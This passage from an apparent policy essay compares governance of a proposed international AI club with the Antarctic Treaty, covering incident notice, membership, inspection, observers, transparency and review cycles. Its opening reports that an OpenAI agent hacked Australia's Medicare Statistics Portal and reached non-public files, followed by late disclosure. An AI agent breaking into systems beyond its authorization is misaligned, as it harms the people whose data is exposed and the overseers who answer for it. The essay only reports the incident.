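According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and reached both public and non-public files. The portal holds data from the public health insurance system. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts to show the delays and the worry in Canberra. Information Age also reported in November that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese,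 considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

In 1983 Australia led the consultative parties in resisting the UN over Antarctica, but on AI it took a complaint to the UN about a technology that other countries' companies control. Australia was a founding member of the network of AI testing institutes, so membership in a small group does not guarantee a prompt warning.

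The second case concerns almost everyone who uses the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, to which both companies will move their own systems by mid-2027.

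People all over the world rely on this cryptography, but one government heard about the threat first and helped decide what everyone else would learn. It did tell at least one ally. The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency.

The companies had a good reason to withhold their methods, because publishing them could help attackers. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", so others might make the same discoveries. A vote among 193 governments on what to publish would not have made anyone safer. Outsiders would have gained more from a rule on when to tell them about a danger to their own systems.

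Both cases suggest that outsiders may need notice more urgently than they need a vote. The Antarctic Treaty requires its parties to give one another advance notice of their expeditions. An AI club could go further and require members to warn any affected state, member or not, within a fixed number of days.

### Remedies and the Antarctic evidence

No developing country has gained a vote since 1990. The consultative parties never tried Bangladesh's idea of a shared regional membership, so there is no evidence on whether it would have worked. An AI club could give several African or South-East Asian states a shared membership if they jointly ran a testing institute.

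Few poor countries could afford a team of AI inspectors alone. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The entry test should also measure how well states can evaluate and regulate AI, so that no state has to join the AI race to qualify.

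Somebody must then decide which applicants have passed, and a neutral secretariat could make that decision less political than it has been for Canada's bid to gain an Antarctic vote. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about 47 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for bilateral ones. They argue that such inspectors' findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The same should be true of a secretariat's findings on applicants.

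They also warn that governments tend not to request a special inspection when a great power protects the suspected violator, and therefore propose that unusual computing activity trigger a challenge automatically. A club led by the United States and China would especially need such a trigger.

A club gives up very little by offering observer seats, and the Antarctic consultative parties offered them early, in 1983. The seats can be of some use to observers because much of what the Antarctic meetings agree on never becomes a formal text. *Decisions at the end of the world* (van Elteren, 2026) classified 1,595 working papers and found that the meetings endorsed about 27 percent without adopting a numbered decision. A state that takes part in the discussion may influence such outcomes without a vote. But only about half of the non-voting parties attended the 2026 meeting, so many of them apparently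 did not think attending was worthwhile. Observers in an AI club would have more influence if they received draft rules early and the members had to answer their objections in writing.

Outsiders need to see the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Van Elteren could trace 793 Antarctic instruments and more than 6,000 papers because the treaty's secretariat makes the records public. He could not establish how often a party had blocked a proposal, since bargaining and objections often go unrecorded. Buchanan and Keohane expect institutions to justify their most important policies in public and give critics time to respond. They presume an institution to be illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it. An AI club would have good reason to keep some information secret, such as methods for breaking encryption, but it could still publish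 its safety thresholds, its votes and the arguments on each side.

Antarctica offers little evidence on sharing benefits, since the mining ban left no mineral income to divide. The deep seabed is a more relevant but discouraging case. A paper from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, argues that the seabed regime went back on its generous promises to developing countries and became a "convention for the rich". An AI club could deliver benefits much sooner by providing computing power, access to models and training for regulators from the start. But members could also control the countries that depended on these benefits by threatening to withdraw them. The founding agreement would have to guarantee access and limit the grounds for ending it.

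Regular reports to the UN would let outsiders question the club in a forum where they have a vote. Velasco and colleagues recommend sharing information with the UN and coordinating meeting schedules, partly to make their summits more legitimate. The Antarctic experience suggests that members and outsiders should negotiate what the reports cover, as they did for the 1984 study, and that the club's founding agreement should require the reports. The UN's Antarctic reports depended on repeated requests from the Assembly and ended when the requests stopped. The UN's AI dialogue has a similar weakness, because the Assembly has not yet authorized a session after May 2027.

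Antarctica provides the best evidence for a review on a fixed date. The environmental protocol requires the parties to review each protected area's management plan at least every five years. Van Elteren studied 84 measures containing such plans, adopted between 1995 and 2012. The parties first amended, replaced or retired 54 percent of them after five years and another 12 percent after six. They left only eight untouched for twelve years. Over the same span, they took no recorded action on about 66 percent of their decisions and 79 percent of their resolutions, which had no such timetable.

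These texts covered different subjects, so the review date may not explain the whole difference. Revising a rule also does not necessarily improve it. Still, an optional review has achieved much less. No consultative party has called a review of the Antarctic Treaty itself, though each has had the right to do so since 1991.

A review every five years would be too infrequent for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. A compulsory review every two years would be more suitable, and it should cover the entry test and the founders' privileges as well as the technical limits. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might also have to reaffirm an institution's founding treaty periodically. In an AI club, this would keep the founders from treating their first agreement as permanent consent.

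### Whether wider voting would weaken safety rules

Opponents of wider voting can point to deadlocks under the Antarctic Treaty. Van Elteren writes that in Hiroshima in 2026, China, with Russia's support, blocked special protection for the emperor penguin although an overwhelming majority favoured it. If 29 parties can deadlock this way, consensus would be a poor way for more than 190 to update safety rules every few months. Many governments outside the leading group also want more access to AI. They might vote to spread powerful models before anyone had made them safe, so a more representative body could protect people less well.

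The deadlock in the penguin case had more to do with the consensus rule than with outsiders. Russia inherited its vote from the Soviet Union, one of the twelve original signatories, and China has had one since 1985. Excluding Malaysia did not prevent the deadlock. A larger AI club could decide by qualified majority, but the United States and China would resist any rule that let others outvote them, much as the claimant states did in Antarctica.

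Small groups do not necessarily choose strict rules. The consultative parties banned mining only after two of their members, partly under public pressure, abandoned the convention that would have allowed it. Governments in an AI club would face a similar conflict of interest because they would be regulating some of their own most valuable companies. Countries that use AI without building it would have less to lose from strict limits on developers, although most have not yet asked for them.

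In 1984, Malaysia's Zain Azraai distinguished between running Antarctic science and dividing mineral wealth. His distinction suggests a compromise for an AI club. Technically capable members could decide quickly whether a model was too dangerous to release, but rules on access, compensation for harm abroad and the admission of new members would need the support of a wider group.

Members would often disagree about which group should decide. A limit on chip exports, for example, is both a safety measure and a decision about which countries can develop an AI industry. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists the balance between global representation and the interests of leading AI nations as a subject for future research. The consultative parties avoided having to strike that balance for minerals by banning mining, but an AI club could not easily ban a technology its members' companies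 already sell.
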